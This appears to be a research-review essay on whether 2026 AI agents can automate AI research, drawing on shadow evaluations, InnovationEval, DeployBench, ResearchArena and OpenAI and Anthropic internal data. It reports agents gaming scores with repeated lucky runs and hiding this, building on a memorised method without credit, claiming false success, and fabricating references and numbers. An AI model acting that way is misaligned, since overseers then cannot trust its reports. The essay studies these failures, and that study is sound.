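The agents did all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. In the TabPFN run, four rented machines kept crashing until the agent traced the problem to a missing system directory and fixed it. People intervened to patch a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The engineering went better than most of the collaborators expected, since nine of 11 had predicted before the runs that an agent would get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

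The graders rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personality paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents had begun well. Both graders said that the first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The personality run also produced one result that its grader, David Africa, found significant: a model trained to imitate the style of harmful answers did not start giving harmful answers in general.

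### Five ways the runs went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the logs, including poor judgement about what a publishable answer needs. The personality agent studied five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) that it seemed to have picked by hand, and measured them mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so this measure could show success even if little else had changed. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the network, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Its grader, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent instead built an alarm that Nguyen thought largely copied earlier work. Its ROC-AUC was 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but only 0.60 on real ones (guessing would score 0.5).

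The agents also responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning their experiments. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the graders later made. For instance, it described the personality traits as hand-picked and pointed out that six unsuccessful statistics did not rule out all others. The agents responded poorly partly because the reviews listed fatal faults alongside minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight.

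The agents rarely started over. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, then spent the rest of the run defending its negative result. Dropping ideas after small tests risks losing good ones. If a test has a 30% chance of detecting a real improvement, an agent that gives up after one negative result will discard a good idea 70% of the time, and three good ideas in a row about a third of the time. Because the agents began with their most ambitious ideas, this habit left them with the weaker ones. They could have given the problem to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they seldom did.

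The agents also showed poor awareness of time and money. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the two agents spent $1,130 and $1,235 on model use. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, 2026) reported similar impatience and poor resource management in older models.

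Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran to a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which is enough for NeurIPS to reject a submission without review. Each agent had one paid credit for the best reviewing tool, but only one agent used its credit. Kirgis and colleagues attribute such lapses to how agents condense their own history on long jobs, which can lose details.

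The failures with budgets and instructions are probably the easiest to fix, because a scaffold could enforce a page limit or stop an agent from finishing early. Judgement seems harder for a scaffold to supply. After their pilot runs, the researchers told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient, but the agents still committed themselves too soon.

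### The same question with another model

To check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Whenever this agent stopped with money left, a program sent it a new review and restarted it. The researchers judged that the agent again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new.

It made the opposite budgeting mistake. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. Most of the money went to testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. A rule against stopping early would not have helped, because the agent needed to plan its spending. It did, however, find and use a real data set in which the data had shifted, while the Opus 4.8 agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

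The researchers also asked Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, to improve the OpenClaw scaffold using the logs of the pilot runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none seemed to address the main problems. Designing a scaffold is a small AI design task, and the model made much the same mistake in it as the agents had made in their research.

### Looking for a better training method

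*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether an agent can discover a training method as good as one that people found. The agent has a score to raise and a strong baseline to beat, so the task is less open than a shadow evaluation. But the agent still has to think of the method, build it, choose the experiments and decide when to give up.

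The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training time and counted only the legitimate part of Sol's improvement, the figure fell to 15%. Even that part seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

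Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. If chance alone makes scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points, even if the method is useless. The agents' records show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

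In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and Sol registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. The same model behaved more honestly when answering a research question than when trying to raise a score. This is only weak evidence that the fixed score was responsible for the difference, because the two tasks differed in other ways too.

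Owen and Bye then tested models that already knew the human method. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while the study was under way, and both showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by building on a partial version of SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments. In a separate run, the researchers gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of the three models matched the original result.

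### Is the gap in judgement or in execution?

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that agents can do the engineering that AI research requires but lack the judgement. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is also a bottleneck, because models fell short even when they already had the idea.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as execution. In the shadow evaluations, the engineering consisted of getting experiments to run. Matching SDPO means getting a method to work as well as it did for its inventors, which takes correct code, suitable settings and the ability to tell a bad method from a bad implementation. Fable 5.1 had good reason to think SDPO works, so its negative experiments should have made it suspect its own code or settings. The TabPFN agent made a similar mistake when it took a few failed tests as proof that an approach was hopeless. Some of what looks like poor execution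 is therefore poor research judgement on a small scale. AIRA2 showed better judgement of this kind in the chemistry contest, when it noticed that an idea had failed because of too little training.

Other evidence suggests that the ideas are also worse than they look. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes experiments with older models in which reviewers judged a language model's research ideas more novel than those of human researchers. When experts carried out the ideas, that advantage disappeared and reviewers preferred the finished human projects. Poor execution by agents can't explain this result, because people did the work. An idea can sound original and still be unlikely to succeed, and experienced researchers are presumably better than models at predicting which ideas will work.

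A confined builder would face both problems. People could give it a promising idea, as Owen and Bye did with Fable 5, but someone would still have to work out why the first attempts failed.

### Stopping before the work is done

Deciding when work is finished matters even in routine engineering. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a published paper, its code and a clean machine, and asked them to set up the machine to run one of the paper's experiments. A hidden program then ran a short version of the experiment. The agents had to work out from the paper what a working set-up had to do.

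Five models attempted 51 of these tasks. Success rates ranged from 7.8% for GPT-5.4-Mini to 51.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent ended the run itself before reaching any limit on time or steps. In 60 of those 102, it reported success.

One task involved AdaLoRA, a method for fine-tuning language models efficiently. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the AdaLoRA library, tried it on a toy model, saw it work and stopped. The paper's experiment fine-tunes a real language model on a language test, and the agent never installed another software package needed for that. This was typical of the three most successful models. In all 32 failed runs that they ended themselves, they had run a meaningful check, but it tested the wrong thing, was too easy or missed a requirement of the task.

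Some early stops came from a lack of skill rather than a lapse of judgement. GPT-5.4-Mini, the weakest model, accounted for 42 of the 102 early stops. When working on an old data-storage system, it failed to adapt the code to a modern library, stopped, and correctly reported that the job was incomplete. GPT-5.3-Codex passed the same task by writing a 52-line compatibility file. Models also varied a good deal in how often they stopped early. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended only 5 of its 27 failed runs itself.

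### A hundred and seventeen papers

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) covers many more cases in less depth. In its set-up, ResearchArena, three agents each wrote three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science. The agents chose their own questions and received only short, general guidelines.

An AI reviewer that read only the papers gave those by Claude Code an average of 5.45 out of 10. On the same scale, human submissions to ICLR, another leading conference, averaged 5.42. But this reviewer can barely tell good papers from bad: its scores for accepted and rejected ICLR papers differed by only 0.25 points, while human reviewers scored the accepted papers 1.52 points higher. The two Opus 4.8 agents in the shadow evaluations used the same tool and cited its favourable reviews in their final reports, although their other reviewers were much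 more critical.

Zhang and colleagues then had agents review each paper together with its code and results, and inspected all 117 themselves. They judged that none was good enough for a top conference.

| Share of papers with this problem | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Kimi Code, K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match the code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Some references are false | 36% | 8% | 72% |
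| The experiments are too limited | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Planned experiments are missing or changed | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Codex reported its work most accurately but planned only about six experiments per paper, and it often presented the result as a pilot study. Kimi Code planned about 13, carried out too few of them and sometimes made up the missing numbers. Claude Code had the fewest problems with the scale of its experiments, but almost a third of its papers misreported something. The agents' experiments were weak for different reasons, and a single missing skill would not obviously explain all of them. When the researchers reran the eight areas that need GPUs on better hardware, the average review score of Codex's papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

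Choosing a research question may be even harder. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that picked its own questions and completed five papers without research advice from people. AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty and generality, and according to the study, such agents most need to improve at choosing questions that matter. These reviewers may be no more reliable than the one in ResearchArena.

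### How much weight these studies can bear

The two most informative studies cover very few cases. The shadow evaluations used two research questions, and InnovationEval has so far used one human method, SDPO. SDPO was a published success, but most human attempts at a new training method probably fail too. No researchers tried to match SDPO under the same limits as the agents.

Africa and Nguyen knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. Either fact could have made them harsher. But their main objections don't depend on a preferred approach, since any reader could see that a few failed signals prove little. The agents' own reviewer made many of the same points, although it rejected every draft, so there is no evidence that it could recognise a good one. A fairer test would mix the agents' papers with papers people wrote in six days, without telling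 reviewers who wrote each one.

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate on self-improving AI, and say they want collaborators with opposing views on the core team in future. Their paper explains that some of them think runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. The requirement to submit a paper may also have hurt the agents. They couldn't report that they had nothing worth publishing, which may have encouraged the TabPFN agent to turn its failures into a sweeping negative claim.

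Newer models have since replaced all the main models in these studies. Owen and Bye say recent models do far better on their task than models from a year earlier would have done. Fable 5's poor result may also be partly artificial because, according to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The studies are therefore weak evidence about what the best agents of late 2026 can do, but better evidence about the order in which agents gained abilities, since they could run a week of experiments before they could reliably decide which were worth running.

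### General reasoning or expertise in ML?

The PostTrainBench runs did not show whether research judgement is general reasoning or expertise that comes from watching many experiments succeed and fail. If it is expertise, a confined builder could perhaps learn it without gaining much general ability.

Similar failures appear outside ML. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examines 800 runs on research tasks in seven domains, and one fault in how agents check their own work appeared in 82.5% of the analyses. In DeployBench, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 52.0% of the AI tasks and 52.6% of the computer systems tasks. In ResearchArena, 40% of the papers in the five areas that need no graphics processor, which include compilers and operating systems, had experiments that were too limited, compared with 56% in the other areas. Reasoning also helped, as Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote much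 worse papers in pilot runs with reasoning turned off.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because beginners make the same kinds of mistakes in any field. Someone new to chemistry and someone new to ML will both run experiments that are too small and stop too early, and each may lack knowledge specific to their field. Failures that recur across fields could therefore come from one general weakness or from a separate lack of expertise in each field.

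Some of the graders' objections clearly drew on experience of failures that published papers seldom record. Africa knew that the harmful behaviour the agent was trying to produce is hard to induce, and suspected that small training sets had caused the failure. Nguyen knew from working in the area that the TabPFN agent's signals don't help.

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) offers evidence that a model can learn a researcher's taste from examples. In the study, 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Leading models agreed only weakly with these ratings. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models and agreed with the scientists about as well as human peer reviewers do. The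 training evidently gave it something that the stronger models lacked despite their general ability. But rating an idea is much easier than rescuing a failing project, and the small model, like MLExpert, began as a general one.

The agents' reviews suggest that a lack of expertise alone doesn't explain their failures. The underlying model could point out that the traits were hand-picked and the evidence too thin, so it had the relevant knowledge in some form, but it failed to see which faults were fatal and act on them. The researchers disagree about why, with some blaming a lack of creativity and others an inability to let go of an early conclusion. Most plausibly, research judgement requires both ML expertise and the ability to change course. Knowing how large a training set must be before a negative result means anything takes ML expertise, but an agent should not need it to change course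 after the fifteenth bad review.

Three kinds of experiment could separate the two more clearly. In one, researchers would interrupt agents at fixed points. Some agents would get general instructions, such as to repeat any test too small to justify rejecting an idea. Others would be told specifics, such as which behaviours rarely appear without large and varied training sets. If the general instructions closed most of the gap, the agents would have had the expertise all along. The researchers would have to instruct the agents rather than advise them, because Opus 4.6 ignored advice about strategy in Lim and colleagues' experiments.

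Researchers could also train one copy of a model on detailed records of ML projects, including decisions to abandon them, and another on similar records from chemistry or history, then test both on unpublished ML questions. The two kinds of training should help about equally if judgement is general, but only the ML records should help much if it is specific to a field.

In the third experiment, an experienced physicist who has never worked in ML and an experienced ML researcher would each direct the same agent on the same unpublished question. The agent would write all the code, and graders would not know who had directed which paper. With enough pairs, the difference in grades would show how much ML experience adds to good general scientific judgement. Until recently, the physicist's lack of coding skill would have spoiled the comparison, but agents can now do the coding.

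## What AI companies and real research work show

AI companies already do something like that last experiment every day. Their researchers direct agents to work on unpublished questions in private code, and the results affect products. Nobody assigns the work at random or hides who did it, so the companies' records can't cleanly separate ML experience from general judgement. But somebody needed each task done, whether or not a program could score it.

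### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finish a research task without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains how the company made similar estimates for January to July. It had an AI classifier examine tasks that researchers had given to coding agents for evidence of how each one turned out. It also estimated how long a person would have needed, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. A task with a clear outcome is probably better specified than most, so this method may overstate success in research as a whole. The September figures also counted successes that needed human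 help, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the November figures use an updated method, and that OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Such a change can raise the success rate even if the agent is no better. Suppose an agent succeeds at 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, it succeeds 40% of the time. If they learn its limits and make 80% of the tasks easy, the rate rises to 58%. But OpenAI found in September that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work than before, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

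### Coding is not always the easy part

OpenAI also broke down success rates by task type for 1 August to 18 October. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* give several of the figures.

| Type of task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
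| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves finished models to users | 25% |

The order of this table is closer to the reverse of what the technical-core hypothesis predicts, which is coding near the top and analysis near the bottom. This is probably partly because success means different things in different rows. An answer to a technical question only has to be right, while serving code has to fit into a large private system and run fast without breaking anything. Writing it also takes the kind of familiarity with a particular system that Kwa and colleagues' outside contractors lacked. "Analysis" may also mean producing the comparison that a researcher asked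 for, which is much easier than deciding what to compare.

The table counts against the view that agents have mastered engineering and lack only judgement, though it doesn't show that their judgement is better than their coding. The 29% for building environments is especially relevant because this work includes turning an aim into a scored task, which MLE-bench and RE-Bench provide ready-made. But building environments also takes a lot of difficult engineering, and the figure doesn't show which part caused the failures.

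The table does not cover deciding what to work on. For its September report, OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by phase of research, using Epoch AI's list, which runs from deciding and designing through building, running and analysing to communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text. This measure understates planning, since a decision to drop a project may take one sentence, while the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines. Still, OpenAI states that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

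### Who had the ideas

OpenAI asked its researchers where the core ideas behind two recent models came from. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), the pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they identified in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

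These are a few people's recollections, and credit for an idea that emerged in conversation is hard to divide. The second researcher's example still makes an interesting contrast with InnovationEval, where agents working alone failed to make a good idea work. With an experienced person in the conversation, the agent only had to find the change, not decide whether the idea was worth saving.

Researchers told OpenAI that agents lack "research taste" and produce work that needs close review before anyone scales it up. TechRadar also lists experiment planning and software quality as weaknesses, and says that work which looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. Similarly, in DeployBench, agents often reported success after checking the wrong thing. One pretraining researcher thought people were still better at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no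 confidence that this would last.

People may overrate a skill that makes them hard to replace. But the same researchers value the agents. In one poll, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. An assistant without much taste can be more useful than a colleague if its user supplies the taste.

### What it means for Claude to lead

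In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. The resulting index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement).

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at level 3 collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, so at least 64% was at level 3.

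"Leads" therefore means less here than in ordinary speech, where the leader of a project usually decides what the project is. A system at level 5 would identify a problem itself, decide what to do about it, test a solution and put it into use. Anthropic found no work at that level. Much of the difference between levels 4 and 5 is that people still frame the problem at level 4, as they do in benchmarks.

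Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records, with its own models as raters. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and the lack of a standard method. A model might rate its own contributions too highly. Written records could also overstate the agents' share, because agents log everything they do, while a researcher may settle the most important question in conversation and record little of it. Either bias would inflate the 26%, but would not easily explain a rise from almost nothing in six months unless the records or the way the models rated work also changed.

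A different Anthropic experiment comes closer to testing research judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June post presenting its internal data, cites such trends as a sign that a system able to develop its own successor could come sooner than most institutions expect.

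The improvement is evidence that models can learn at least part of research judgement. But someone had already found the difficult points and asked for a decision at each one, so the test didn't measure whether an agent working alone would notice them. In Lim and colleagues' experiments, Opus 4.6 never stopped to reconsider its strategy, even with good advice.

### An outside look at Anthropic

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic between August and October 2026 using internal data, interviews with staff and scores for unreleased models. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October. Most of AI's contribution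 came from helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers reported "signs of life".

This is better evidence than the company's own index, because METR has no product to sell and looked at the resulting models as well as the activity. It is still a judgement about causes, and Anthropic controlled what METR could publish. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the study, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would have been the most useful part for this report, since it might show which kinds of work limit progress once agents do most of the coding.

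Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling its overall progress by making staff more productive would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts this. If the observed gain really meant working four times as fast, ten times that gain would mean working 40 times as fast, and Redwood guesses that working about five times as fast would be enough. Anthropic's estimate implies that even extremely fast work would leave most of the delay in place, because of other bottlenecks such as waiting for computing time or choosing the wrong experiments. If Redwood is right, ordinary research labour is a much larger part of the bottleneck, and agents that supply it would speed up overall progress.

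### Minutes at work, hours on benchmarks

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the companies' records with benchmark results. After an adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools, the records show that agents' success rate falls below 80% on tasks that take a human longer than about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks put these limits at about six and nine hours, which is 41 and 33 times as long.

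Some of the difference comes from how people measure the length of a task. Benchmark times usually come from skilled people who are new to the problem, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If the companies' estimates assume such an expert, a gap of three or four times would remain. That gap could plausibly arise because researchers doing real work may reject code for reasons that no scoring program would check. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, whereas Kwa and colleagues found agents improving at similar rates on messy and clean tasks. The OpenAI data behind Naam's claim cover only June to October, a period when the mix of delegated tasks may have changed, so it is too early to prefer either finding.

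Models with similar benchmark scores can also differ in everyday use. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. Astra scores about the same on Artificial Analysis's general index as Claude Fable 5.2 at its second-highest setting. This account is one commentator's reading of users' reactions, but it fits the earlier evidence that models can differ greatly on particular kinds of work despite a strong general factor. Mowshowitz also finds Astra very good at producing work that AI graders rate highly. If so, companies that use AI to judge their agents' work could overestimate how much of it is good.

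### What a research job contains

In 2025, Epoch AI took 14 tasks that medical scientists do from O*NET, a US survey of occupations, and asked which ones an AI system could perform through abstract reasoning alone, which it took to include coding and writing. It counted six, including writing articles and grant applications, but only one of the five most important tasks. Epoch AI then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex use of a computer and those that need someone physically present. Much of the work fell outside the first group, so Epoch AI expected AI to take over many ordinary jobs first.

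The argument is weaker for AI research than for medicine. Handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples are important parts of a medical scientist's job, but an AI researcher can do nearly everything through a computer. There are other reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. Its researchers are expensive, so even costly agents can pay for themselves. Regulation rarely requires a person to do the work. AI companies understand the job well and have detailed records of how their staff do it. Failure also matters less in research than in surgery, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones.

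That last advantage depends on recognising the excellent idea. In the shadow evaluations, agents dropped their most promising directions after small tests, so having many ideas helped them little. At OpenAI, researchers still do most of the work of separating good ideas from bad ones.

Several of the tasks that Epoch AI thought abstract reasoning could not cover also remain after the laboratory work is removed. One is planning and directing studies, which is among the three most important tasks on the medical scientists' list. A builder confined to AI research would not need to handle tissue samples, but someone would still have to plan and direct its studies.
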